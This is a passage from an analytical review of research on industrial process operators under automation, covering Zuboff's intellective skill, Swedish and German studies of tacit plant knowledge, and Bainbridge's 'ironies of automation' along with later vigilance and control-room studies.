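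It is less awkward if the company could keep the savings without keeping the operators involved. Once someone has found a cheaper recipe, managers can make it standard and enforce it on every shift. Taylor recommended something very similar, and Braverman would have recognized it. The mill would lose the improvements that operators had not yet found, which appear in nobody's accounts. Managers may have had better reasons too. A change that saves money in the bleach plant can cause trouble on the paper machine, and four shifts each running their own experiments would make the process harder to control. But this would justify asking operators to clear their changes with someone, a much milder step than taking the system away.

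Managers at Tiger Creek took over cost analysis from operators, much as engineers took over process analysis in the mills that Vallas and Beck studied. There is also evidence from Tiger Creek that the operators had been doing the work well.

### Whether operators' understanding grew

The profitable changes are good evidence that operators could reason from data and act on what they found, but weaker evidence that they had come to understand the process better. The system gave them prices, which they had lacked before, and people often make better choices than equally capable people who have less information. The operators' success may have shown how much they already knew, since those who worked out the savings had spent years forming the guesses that the computer let them check.

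Saving money on a normal day is also only one part of operator judgment, and it has little to do with recognizing that a pump is failing or a sensor has drifted. An operator who learned to optimize chemicals might have become better at spotting these faults too, because both tasks require understanding how the vessels affect one another, but nobody at Tiger Creek tested this.

Evidence from elsewhere in the book is less encouraging. At the most advanced of the mills, according to Management Today, operators lost concentration so badly that managers told them to write logs by hand, although the operators knew that the computer was already recording everything. Having the most data did not guarantee the most engaged operators. Zuboff wrote that intellective skill develops "only haltingly" where managers keep tight control, and that it needs several things besides data, including education,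 colleagues to reason with, a job that gives operators a reason to look at the data, and pay or other incentives that make the effort seem worthwhile. In 1981 she had warned that work could demand close mental attention all day and still be dull.

The list is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If operators at a mill fail to learn, a supporter can nearly always find some condition that the mill did not meet. Burton-Jones found it remarkable that nobody had tested such a famous theory. Of the 186 articles that cited the book in nine leading information systems journals up to 2011, he classed only 33 as engaging with it in any detail. Most of the others took a general idea from it, and the chapters on how workers develop intellective skill were among the least used. His search did not cover psychology or the sociology of work, so researchers there may have tested parts of the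 theory without mentioning Zuboff.

Zuboff also interviewed operators soon after conversion. Maja-Lisa Perby, a Swedish researcher who studied process operators, objected that Zuboff's study covered only the transition. The timing helps show what operators lost, because they could still compare the two ways of working, but it seriously weakens claims about what they would gain. By Zuboff's own account, mastery comes only after long practice with the data. A researcher who studies recently converted workplaces can record people beginning to reason from a screen, but has to infer whether they will master it.

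It also provides little information about people hired later, and Penn and Scattergood's study of British paper mills has the same gap. Operators who had come from the mill floor could picture a room full of pulp from memory, but a newcomer has to build that picture from diagrams, training and occasional visits. A bank manager whom Zuboff interviewed for the 1981 paper thought the difference was already visible. He said new staff had never worked with the manual procedures, so they never saw or understood the processes, and some wrote programs that did not reflect how the operation really worked. One manager's complaint about junior staff is weak evidence by itself.

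A fair test would follow two groups of newly hired operators for several years, give only one group the data and freedom that Zuboff recommended, and then present both with the same unfamiliar faults. Work-redesign experiments have come closer to this than her interviews could. Zuboff did show that some operators could do analytical work their managers had not expected, and that they could lose the chance to do it for reasons unrelated to their ability.

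### How much managers decide

The book argues that managers can choose whether to use information technology to develop people or to control them, and Zuboff urged them to develop people. The Los Angeles Times' review, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), reports that she nevertheless expected managers to use computers to scrutinize workers in the short term. By the mid-1990s she was more pessimistic. In *The Emperor's New Information Economy*, she rejected the popular conclusion that an information economy had replaced the industrial one. *Information Technology and Changes in Organizational Work* (Orlikowski, Walsham and Jones, 1996) summarizes her argument that companies had concentrated on downsizing and efficiency and had largely kept their assumptions about work and control.

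If so many managers in different companies made the same choice, something besides personal preference was probably influencing them. Zuboff suggested that one influence was the market. She expected companies to develop their operators' skills mainly when they had to, such as when customers wanted better quality or when the process still had unknowns that only an attentive operator could work out. A mill making an ordinary product by a settled recipe would face little of this pressure.

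Duncan Gallie, a British sociologist, had found another influence ten years earlier. For *In Search of the New Working Class* (1978), he compared four BP refineries, two in Britain and two in France. Blauner had expected automation to reconcile workers to their employers, while the French sociologist Serge Mallet had expected highly automated workers to become more militant and demand control of the enterprise. If technology determined workers' attitudes, one of these predictions should have been right about all four refineries.

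British refinery workers largely accepted management's authority, while French workers running similar equipment resented it much more. Gallie attributed the difference to how managers and unions dealt with each other in each country. British managers negotiated many working arrangements with union representatives in the refinery. French managers kept more decisions to themselves and faced unions that were more interested in mobilizing workers against the system than in helping to run the plant.

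Gallie's comparison is good support for half of Zuboff's view. Similar technology led to different workplaces, so the design of a control system does not determine how much say operators will have. The comparison is also better controlled than one between Piney Wood and Cedar Bluff, because the owner and the industry were the same. But Gallie was studying attitudes, authority and conflict. He did not measure whether British operators diagnosed faults better than French ones, and a more contented workforce may not understand its refinery any better.

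His results also make it harder to attribute the decision to individual managers. BP's managers in Dunkirk worked for the same company as their colleagues in Scotland but still ran their refinery in a recognizably French way. A manager at Tiger Creek who wanted operators to keep the cost system would have faced similar constraints, including superiors who judged managers by how firmly they were in control and a pay structure that offered operators nothing for the extra work.

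## The view that judgment depends on contact with the plant

Zuboff expected operators to move from action-centered skill, which relied on touch, smell and hearing, to reasoning about data. Several Swedish and German researchers thought operators never fully made this move. In their account, good operators understood the screen because they knew the equipment behind it, and they kept going back to it to stay familiar with it. If they were right, a company could give operators all the data and freedom Zuboff recommended and still get poor judgment from people who had never worked outside the control room.

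### Seeing through the screen

Maja-Lisa Perby, who had herself studied automation in pulp production, thought that the difficulties Zuboff saw belonged only to the period just after conversion. *Handling the unexpected* (Nilsson, 1998) summarizes the argument of her book *Konsten att bemästra en process* ("The Art of Mastering a Process", 1995). Perby held that, in the long term, operators learn to run the process from a screen by re-establishing and maintaining contact with the physical plant. In her view, their knowledge is still rooted in manual work, but they also learn to work out from the data what is happening on the factory floor.

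Perby did not think that time solved everything. Operators who spend their shifts away from the equipment have to "see through" the screen to notice a disturbance, and this is hard to learn. They also have to tell a real disturbance from a false reading caused by faulty hardware. Suppose the screen shows a reactor's temperature falling from 80 °C to 60 °C in ten seconds. An operator who knows how much liquid the vessel holds, and how slowly it normally cools, will suspect the sensor. But the controller acts on the reading and will already be closing the cooling valve, even if the reactor is still hot, so the operator has to decide quickly whether the temperature really fell or the sensor failed.

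### The Chemitech factory

Nilsson, then a doctoral student at Lund University, studied a factory that was partway through automation. Chemitech, a division of the chemical company Perstorp, made liquid chemicals, mostly for other parts of the company. Sixteen of its thirty employees were process operators, who worked in three shifts. They looked after nine reactor systems, two fully automated, two partly automated and five manual. The company planned to automate the rest soon. Many of the reactions gave off heat and needed close supervision.

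Operators rotated every three weeks among manual, partly automated and fully automated reactors. An operator who spent one period on each kind would go six weeks between turns on a manual reactor.

Nilsson thought Chemitech differed from the pulp mills that Zuboff and Perby had studied because its operators had to be ready at any moment to run the automated reactors by hand. If the power or compressed air failed, a backup system allowed manual control for a limited time, which operators used to bring every reaction in progress to a stable state. They had to know which operations each reactor needed and where in the building to carry them out, and when several reactions were under way, they had to choose which to deal with first. The layout was also changing, because the company was moving and replacing valves to prepare more reactors for automation.

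### What the written instructions leave out

Chemitech had written instructions for every product, listing the raw materials, the temperature at each stage and the target quality. A typical step was "vacuum cooling at 70 degrees in 25 minutes". Vacuum cooling works because lowering the pressure above a liquid makes it boil at a lower temperature, and boiling carries heat away. Water boils at 100 °C at normal atmospheric pressure, but at 70 °C when the pressure is a little under a third of that.

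To do this step on a manual reactor, the operator ran a pump that drew air out of the vessel and gradually closed the valve that let air in. While turning the valve, the operator listened to the reactor and looked back and forth between the pressure and temperature meters until the temperature reached the prescribed level. A sticky note on each reactor listed rough valve settings for different temperatures, and both beginners and experienced operators used these notes.

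The operator also had to decide when to start a batch. The factory took its cooling water from a creek that ran through the village, so the water was warmer in summer, and the reactors shared the available cooling capacity. Before starting, a good operator considered the season and checked what the other reactors were doing.

When a reaction was hard to run safely, operators took a precaution that was not in the instructions. They pumped the air out of a vessel next to the reactor and kept it ready as a "vacuum reserve". If the reaction began to get out of control, they could open the connection between the two vessels, and the pressure in the reactor would drop quickly. They prepared the reserve on hot summer days, for instance, when the cooling water might not be enough.

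Nilsson classed most of what these operators knew as tacit knowledge, or know-how that people cannot fully put into words. Piore's *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* traces the term to Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. Riding a bicycle and recognizing a face are standard examples. Nilsson adds that no knowledge is completely tacit or completely articulated. For example, the sticky notes put part of the valve-turning skill into words, and somebody who had never done vacuum cooling could not follow the instruction to do it.

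The vacuum reserve is less tacit than it first seems, since Nilsson described it in two sentences and the company could have added it to the instructions. The right time to prepare one would be harder to specify, although a rule based on the creek's temperature and the number of reactors running might cover most cases. So when operators retire, a factory loses some knowledge that it could have recorded. Osvalder (2016), in *Tyst kunskap och kompetens*, reports on a Swedish project to develop a method for finding the hidden knowledge of older process operators and passing it on to their organization. Piore considers it an open question how much of such knowledge anyone could codify.

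Chemitech's operators also corrected faulty instructions. A central laboratory developed new products in volumes of a few litres, and the factory then made them in volumes often a thousand times larger. Reactions that give off heat are harder to cool at that scale, because a vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much wall to cool it through. Experienced operators often found flaws in the laboratory's instructions when they first ran a new product in the large reactors, and the instructions were then changed.

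A newcomer could normally run one reactor system after a few weeks beside an experienced operator, but learning to handle most products on all the reactors took several years. Braverman quoted a similarly short period, three weeks, for training a distiller in Lyons. The years needed at the reactors suggest that such figures can leave out much of what an operator has to learn.

Much of the knowledge belonged to the shift more than to any one person. Operators solved problems together, and even experienced ones sometimes needed help. When production managers compared how people ran the same process, they found small differences within each shift and larger ones between shifts. Nilsson took this as a sign that each shift had its own tradition. But some shifts were probably running the process less well than others, and colleagues who had all learned the same habit would be unlikely to notice.

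### What the operators wanted to learn

Nilsson held unstructured interviews with eleven of the sixteen operators and counted the things they most often said they needed to know better.

| Area | Operators who mentioned it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Correct actions in emergencies | 8 |
| Structure of the backup system | 6 |
| Handling smaller disturbances | 5 |
| Handling equipment failure | 4 |
| Finding their way around the factory | 3 |

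Eleven people is a small sample, but it was most of the operators in the factory. Even if none of the other five shared the worry, half of all Chemitech's operators were unsure what to do in an emergency. The figures may also be too low, since people in an unstructured interview don't mention everything. They don't measure how well the operators would have coped, and they are weak evidence about other factories, since perhaps few of them depend on manual backup in the same way.

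A simple version of the contact view does not easily explain these answers. Operators still ran five of the nine reactors by hand and regularly rotated back to them, yet most of those interviewed felt unprepared for emergencies, and three wanted to know their way around the building better. Running a reactor by hand on an ordinary day probably teaches people to adjust valves and listen for trouble but gives them little practice with a backup system they seldom use.

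Nilsson also worried about future operators, who would get very little training in manual control and would not have the same chance to develop the skill. He thought that, in the long run, the ability to handle critical disturbances might erode and the risk of accidents might increase.

He thought his early findings agreed well with Perby's. But Chemitech was still automating, so his findings there could not confirm her claims about operators many years after automation.

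### Sensory knowledge in German control rooms

The German research was broader. In *Technik und Erfahrung*, Böhle and Rose (1992) studied operators at eight plants in seven industries, including chemicals, oil refining, power supply and steel. Twelve of the fourteen control rooms had computerized control systems, and the other two had traditional instruments. The researchers interviewed operators and managers, held group discussions and watched people at work, filming them in most cases.

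Operators said they saw the plant in their minds while looking at the screen, like a photograph or film. These pictures were selective. One operator had three tanks on his display but pictured the middle one larger and more clearly than the others because it often gave trouble. Operators also had a sense of time that some called an inner clock. One knew when oil from a newly connected tank would arrive and which alarms would sound on the way, so he would notice if the oil was late.

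The operators insisted that they could form these pictures only because they had worked at the equipment. They had to walk along a pipe to learn its route, because studying plans or models was not enough. Many thought they learned most by repairing things, which taught them things about individual machines that no general course could. For example, one operator knew that autoclave 24, a pressure vessel, needed a few more grams of an ingredient than the others because its wall had a white coating.

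Operators out in the plant used all their senses. They listened to furnaces, pumps and valves, and touched pipes to judge from the temperature whether anything was flowing through them and what it was. A chemical operator with fifteen years' experience claimed that his nose was faster than the automatic alarm. A valve that leaked but still worked might not show up in the control room, or the board operator might see only the effects of the leak and not know their cause.

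Böhle calls this way of working "subjectifying action" in *Relevance of Experience-based Work in Modern Processes*, an English summary that draws mostly on metalworking. People who work this way use several senses at once, take their feelings seriously, compare the situation with ones they remember, and try something to see how the equipment responds. Böhle contrasts it with "objectifying action", in which people take exact readings and reason from theory without emotion. Böhle and Rose found that operators needed both. One worker estimated that a planned search would find about half of all faults and that the rest required trial and error.

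Remembered cases can mislead operators, because two faults may look alike but have different causes. Böhle and Rose acknowledged this but argued that operators corrected each other by discussing what they had seen. The differences between shifts at Chemitech make this safeguard look less reliable than they suggest.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also went out of date. One operator said that people away from the equipment could stop understanding it, sometimes within a few weeks. If so, a year outside at the start of a career is useful but not enough. At some plants, operators moved between the control room and the equipment almost daily, and at others they did so at intervals of six months or more. Some operators never did, and a few who had no official chance to visit the equipment went to see it in their free time. Further automation was making contact rarer, because it removed manual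 tasks outside and companies then employed fewer people there.

Böhle wanted designers to give workers access to the process, some direct manual control, and jobs that combined planning with carrying out the plan. He denied any nostalgia for old machines.

### Whether contact is necessary

All these researchers relied heavily on operators who had learned their job at the equipment and believed there was no other way to learn it. The operators may be right, but having learned in only one way, they are poor judges of whether another would work. It helps to consider separately how contact affects an operator's work on a given day, their handling of a take-over, and their understanding.

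On a given day, someone or something other than the board operator can detect the leak or the rough-sounding pump. Field operators can report by radio, and Böhle and Rose describe them as an extension of the board operator's senses. Companies can also install gas detectors and vibration sensors. Human senses are most useful for noticing things that nobody has thought to measure, and much less useful for checking a measurement, since nobody can feel whether a reactor is at 80 °C or 83 °C.

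A manual take-over like Chemitech's requires contact with the plant, because someone has to find the right valve and turn it. The interviews suggest that doing this takes specific practice as well as general familiarity with the building.

It is harder to say whether understanding depends on contact with the plant. An operator who had never seen a reactor could reject the sudden fall from 80 °C to 60 °C, because five tonnes of water would have to lose heat at about 40 megawatts to cool that fast. *Improving the Mastery of Work and the Development of the Work Process* (Leppänen, 2001) describes programs in several pulp and paper mills that tried to build on this kind of reasoning. They aimed at conceptual mastery by systematically analysing and modelling the work. But theory could explain why the coating in autoclave 24 mattered only after somebody had looked inside and found it.

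Needing contact with the plant is also different from needing the manual work that operators did before automation. Piore watched factories install new equipment over several decades. Engineers ran it first and then handed it to less educated workers, who came to understand it in a different way that they had trouble explaining. They developed this tacit knowledge by using the new machines, not by inheriting it from an older craft. Operators who start at a screen may likewise develop a feel for the process that their predecessors lacked. The inner clock could be one example, since an operator could learn from the display how long oil takes to arrive.

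The power supply operators Böhle and Rose studied could be very far from their equipment. They rarely met the people who worked beside it and spoke to them mainly by telephone. If contact were indispensable, these operators should have diagnosed faults worse than those who could walk out and look. But the researchers were trying to describe how people worked, and reported no such comparison. Their study of fourteen control rooms shows that operators in very different industries rely on their senses and on mental pictures of the plant, but not how often those operators were right or how often they smelled a fault before an alarm went off. Testing whether judgment depends on contact would require experiments that give manual experience to some people and withhold it from others.

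A computer tool may be able to substitute for contact with the plant. Nilsson worked with a Chemitech operator to design one in which people could click on valves in photographs of the factory and practise responding to failures. Messeter's dissertation, *Operatörens blick* (Lund, 2000), evaluated a tool of this kind at a chemical plant. Experienced operators discussed deliberately sparse scenarios and filled in the missing details from their own knowledge. They showed signs of learning and appeared to discover flaws in how they worked. This is encouraging for people who already know the plant, but recruits could not fill in the gaps in the same way and might need the more lifelike pictures that Böhle and Rose's operators found unnecessary.

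German researchers also tried teaching the skill directly. *Hightech-Gespür* (Bauer, Böhle and colleagues, 2005) reports on a vocational training trial in the chemical industry built around working and learning from experience. Such a trial makes sense only if newcomers can acquire a feel for the process without having worked in the plants of the 1960s.

Later evidence suggests that this feel was not limited to one generation of operators. Böckler Impuls (2021), the newsletter of a German trade-union foundation, summarizes a study of digitalized chemical companies, which found that feel, intuition and experience still played a central role. An operator who was twenty when the first distributed control systems appeared in 1975 would have been 66 in 2021, so most of the workforce must have started after screens began to replace panels. The study relied on what people in the industry said, and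 skilled workers have an interest in saying that experience matters. Many of them had probably also spent time at the equipment, so it is unclear whether they could have developed the same feel from the screen alone.

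## The view that the supervisor's job contradicts itself

Zuboff, Perby and Böhle disagreed about what operator judgment rests on, but all three thought a plant could preserve it under the right conditions. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how process operators think, saw a problem in the job itself. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people might expect.

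Some premises of her argument depend on operators' skills fading, while others would apply even to an operator who never forgot anything. Evidence against one premise may therefore not weaken the others.

### The tasks designers leave behind

Bainbridge began with designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. She thought designers' own errors could be a major source of operating problems, although people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These form "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support for doing them.

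In the reactor with the water-cooled jacket, for example, a designer can automate the cooling valve because the rule for adjusting it fits on one line. Nobody can write a rule for every fault that might make the reactor overheat, so the operator still has to diagnose them. But operators used to learn how the reactor behaves by adjusting the valve. Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

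Bright had concluded that a worker who patrols self-correcting machinery needs hardly any skill. Bainbridge, considering the same trend, concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. The two claims are compatible if Bright's is about normal operation and Bainbridge's is about what happens when something goes wrong. Operators may have to step in less often as control systems improve, but when they do, they face problems the designers did not foresee or could not solve.

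### Taking over

An operator who takes over from the automation has to steady the process and find out what is wrong with it. Bainbridge cited studies in which operators moved a process to a new level by hand. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the process moved smoothly and quickly to its target. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. She thought physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine sense of when to make a correction and how large it should be for a given error.

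A simplified example shows why gain and timing matter. Suppose a reactor is four degrees too hot, the operator reads the temperature every five minutes, and each correction takes effect one reading late. If e(n) is the error at the nth reading, and g is the share of the error that the operator tries to remove each time, then:

e(n+1) = e(n) − g·e(n−1)

An operator who removes a quarter of the error each time sees errors of 4, 4, 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.75 degrees. One who tries to remove all of it each time sees 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 and 4, and the reactor's temperature keeps swinging as long as the operator continues. The second operator aims for the right temperature but makes each new correction before seeing what the last one did.

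Skilled operators avoid this by relying on their knowledge of how the process responds. An operator who is out of practice has to wait for feedback, and may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction. Undoing their mistakes adds to their work. This tends to happen when something has already gone wrong, so Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

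To find the fault, an operator has to work out a new strategy from knowledge of how the process can behave. Bainbridge thought people acquired such knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and could recall it quickly only if they used it often. She compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She thought classroom theory without practice would do little good, because operators would understand little of it and soon forget it. She gave no measurements of how quickly either kind of skill fades, so the paper cannot show whether the loss takes months or decades.

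Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Someone who has been running a plant knows the latest readings and has already worked out what follows from them, for example that a tank will be full by ten o'clock and that they should cut the feed before then. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before they took over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching, and suddenly has to act, must decide with very little information. This is part of what researchers later called the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching a process detect failures less well and recover more slowly than people who have been controlling it.

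Even operators who controlled the plant by hand every working day, and whose skills were in good order, needed to arrive early to learn its current state. However, Bainbridge did not say how common arriving early was or how much worse operators performed without it. She also pointed out that knowing the current state does not help with a failure that develops within seconds and gives no warning, because only an automatic response is fast enough. Her premise therefore matters most for faults that leave an operator a few minutes to respond.

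### "Riding on their skills"

The first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If a plant runs well for fifteen years after converting to computer control, its managers may credit the computers and cut back on training. But part of the credit may belong to operators who learned the process by running it by hand, and the managers will find out how much only after those operators retire.

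This makes a company's own record a poor guide to whether its operators will cope in future. Refresher practice may be enough for experienced operators who have forgotten what they knew, but not for newcomers who never learned it.

The 2021 findings from digitalized German chemical companies contradict the prediction about later generations, because feel and experience still mattered there. A possible explanation comes from Bainbridge, who wrote that operators get a lot of experience of controlling and thinking about the process in their normal work when alarms are frequent. Skills should therefore fade most in the plants that run best. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which would be hard to justify to a manager whose plant has not had a serious upset for years.

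Bainbridge also raised a problem for Zuboff's expectation that good data would deepen operators' understanding. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to work out what it means. Bainbridge speculated that a screen that presents the process so clearly that nobody has to think about it may help operators respond quickly but teach them little.

Operators have their own reasons to want practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be there at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. Blauner had counted responsibility among the rewards of chemical work, but Bainbridge thought that a "very boring but very responsible" job was one of the worst types if the operator lacked the skill to meet the responsibility. Some operators therefore insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status that their work no longer justified.

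### Watching for rare events

An operator who can't take over might still monitor the automation and call someone more experienced when it fails. Bainbridge thought this wouldn't solve the problem, because the more experienced person also needs recent practice. She also doubted that people could monitor the automation effectively.

Bainbridge's evidence came from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for signals that rarely appear. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, links the subject to surveillance problems in the Second World War. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. From his work, Bainbridge concluded that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour.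 She argued that it was therefore "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so alarms had to do it.

Operators may not notice when the alarms fail, because they will not watch an alarm system closely if it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log, as managers did at Zuboff's most advanced pulp mill, does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as it did with the scale in the reactor's cooling jacket.

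The experiments don't justify the word "impossible." They show a vigilance decrement, in which people respond more slowly or miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* describes research in which performance fell more steeply on harder tasks. People became slower and less accurate when the signals were fainter or they had a second task, while clearer signals and advance warnings helped, so half an hour is not a fixed limit.

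Motivation may not help much, though. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured workload and stress on two types of vigilance task. They concluded that watching takes effort and that people run short of the attention it requires, rather than ceasing to try and becoming mindless, as some psychologists had proposed. If Grier and colleagues are right, telling operators to concentrate harder will help less than changing what they have to look for.

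### What operators do in nuclear control rooms

Roth, Mumaw, Vicente and Burns examined whether monitoring a real plant resembles the vigilance experiments. For *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), they observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours in total. Kluge, drawing on Vicente's work, describes a Canadian control room where operators ran four reactors from one large open space. Each operator ran one reactor with the help of support staff and could see the panels and alarms of the other three.

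*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* found almost the opposite difficulty from the one in the laboratory. Operators had to work out which changes on a noisy display mattered and pursue them, rather than search a quiet display for a faint abnormality. They adapted their displays and also offloaded some of their thinking onto the interface. For instance, an operator who expected a tank to fill might set an alarm just above the current level as a reminder. The researchers called this monitoring "knowledge-driven" because operators chose what to look at based on what they knew about the plant.

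The follow-up with eleven operators at a more automated plant produced similar results. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that operators actively regulated their workload to keep it manageable. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) found that these operators used many of the same strategies as operators in the older control rooms but usually carried them out differently. Operators with a fixed panel had to add possibilities that its designers had left out, while those with computer displays had to select from many possibilities the ones that suited the moment. Selecting them required more knowledge of the interface, but not more knowledge of the plant.

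Some of the noise comes from the control room's own equipment. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, observed five crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for about 24 hours. The alarm system did not adjust for whether the reactor was running or shut down, so tests just after a shutdown set off many pointless alarms. The tests also disturbed the automation, and one operator could not tell whether a test or a real fault had stopped some equipment. Another time, a leaking tank threatened to shut the reactor down. The control room had no alarm for the tank's level, only a chart on an auxiliary panel, and a field operator found the leak while walking around the plant.

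Carvalho and colleagues chose to study start-up and shutdown, when operators are busiest, so their study provides little evidence about uneventful nights. *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers supervising automation, found that the signallers monitored actively when they thought they might have to make a decision, and more passively when little was happening. How they divided their time varied considerably from person to person, even at workstations with similar conditions.

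These studies refute Bainbridge's picture of normal monitoring, at least for the plants they covered. Operators there were not passively watching a still display, so the half-hour limit from the laboratory does not apply to them directly. But nobody counted the faults these operators missed. A busy, resourceful operator can still overlook an important slow drift, particularly if other changes compete for attention.

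The findings also give more weight to another of her premises. If operators monitor by deciding what to look for, they need to know how the plant should behave, and she expected this knowledge to fade or never to form. Someone without it might watch the same display and not know what to look for. Noise may even have helped the Canadian operators keep using their knowledge, so operators would not necessarily monitor a quieter plant better.

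*Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, by Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, reports an MIT experiment on people without such knowledge. After ten to fifteen minutes of training, 36 novices each watched a simulated reactor for up to four hours. Of those whose alarm sounded after an hour and a half, 92% cleared it, compared with 58% at two and a half hours and 33% at three and a half. On average, participants spent 44% of their time attending to something unrelated to the reactor. Of the 18 who were allowed books, phones and the internet, 8 cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 who were not.

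The drop from 92% to 33% exaggerates the effect of waiting. The session ended at four hours, so the last group had only thirty minutes to clear the alarm, and successful participants took 51 minutes on average. The middle group had ninety minutes, so the time limit is less likely to explain its lower success rate. Because the alarm alerted participants to the fault, the experiment measured how well they acted after a long wait more than how well they noticed a fault. Time spent looking away did not predict how well a participant dealt with the alarm.

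Some evidence suggests that inattention also matters among professionals. *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks* cites a Korean database in which human error accounted for about 20% of unplanned nuclear shutdowns between 2000 and 2011. Insufficient attention was the largest cause of those errors, at over 26%, which suggests that it contributed to roughly one unplanned shutdown in twenty. But "insufficient attention" could describe an operator worn down by monotony or one dealing with six alarms, and the two would need opposite kinds of help.

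### Checking a machine that decides better

A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge saw two problems with this. First, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which can be difficult when, for example, the right temperature changes throughout a batch. Training or special displays can help, but the second problem is that the computer makes decisions faster, takes more into account and applies more exact criteria than a person can, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.

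Operators can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. If the company is using the computer because human judgment is not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

This premise applies to fewer cases than it first appears to, because people can often judge a result without being able to produce it. An operator can see whether a reactor is at 80 °C, and check the reading against a second thermometer, without repeating the controller's calculation. Checking is much harder when the result takes a long time to appear, or when nobody can see what the alternatives would have achieved. For example, a computer might raise today's output by running a reactor hotter, which slowly damages the catalyst that makes the reaction work. Every reading may look fine for months, and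 an operator who suspected a problem would have trouble proving that the computer had made the wrong trade-off.

The words "in real time" also matter, because an engineer with the records and a free week can check decisions that the computer made in seconds. Such a check may reveal a faulty rule before it does serious harm, but it doesn't help the operator who has to decide tonight whether to overrule the computer.

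### How the argument has fared

Strauch's 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*, named after Bainbridge's paper, examined what had happened to these problems since 1983. Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the ironies were still unresolved and would probably stay that way, because nobody can guarantee a system free of unforeseen faults. Companies, regulators and the public will therefore keep demanding that people be available to step in.

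Most of Strauch's evidence comes from aircraft and ships. In one case, a cruise ship's officer took over the steering from an automated navigation system and made the ship's turns worse, injuring 298 people. Strauch says this almost exactly matches the oscillation that Bainbridge predicted, but he does not show that the officer's steering had deteriorated through disuse. The officer had just taken over the watch and did not know which settings the captains had entered, so the case better supports the premise about knowing the current state.

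Strauch added some further ironies. Automation can hide an operator's existing weaknesses. For example, a pilot who struggles with difficult approaches can let the autopilot fly them. Designers also keep adding functions that operators don't need and that training doesn't cover. He cites a 2013 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that pilots often learned to use the automation on their own during ordinary flights. This goes beyond the skill loss that concerned Bainbridge, since these pilots may never have understood the automation.

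He also acknowledged that accidents had become rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, and by 2017 the most recent fatal one involving a commercial jet there had been in 2013. This looks like a strong objection to her argument, but accident totals can fall even while people get worse at taking over:

accidents = occasions that need a person × share that the person handles badly

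If better automation means that people must step in 5 times a year instead of 100, but they handle 20% of those cases badly instead of 2%, accidents fall from two a year to one. A company would be right to install the automation, and Bainbridge would still be right about its operators, so accident totals alone cannot settle whether she is right.

Strauch's cases have the opposite weakness. He chose accidents that illustrated the ironies and did not compare them with take-overs that went well, which are rarely investigated. The cases show that the failures Bainbridge described can happen, but not how often they do.

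### Dekker's criticism of the usual remedies

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker apply the idea of irony to the field that had tried to solve Bainbridge's problem. That field, human factors, tries to fit people and machines to each other. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that since the 1940s it has treated people as unreliable machine parts and has used training, procedures, design and more automation to try to reduce the variation in how they work.

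Hollnagel and Dekker argue that each of these remedies depends on the variation it is supposed to remove. They use "work-as-imagined" for the picture that designers and managers have of how people do a job. What people do in practice, or "work-as-done", always differs from that picture because conditions change and nobody can anticipate everything, so workers have to close the gap. In one hospital, anaesthetists had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. The Canadian nuclear operators did something similar when they adapted their displays.

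The contradiction is clearest in procedures. An organization trains people to follow instructions and then relies on them to notice when the instructions don't apply. Designers imagine a worker who is "compliant for the most part but creative when necessary". Bainbridge had made much the same complaint when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

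Hollnagel and Dekker also reject the assumption that a company can replace a person with a machine and leave everything else unchanged. Such a replacement works only for parts that do not interact. When a controller takes over the cooling valve, the operator loses practice and notices different things. Adding automation to make up for inattentive operators could therefore leave them with even less to attend to.

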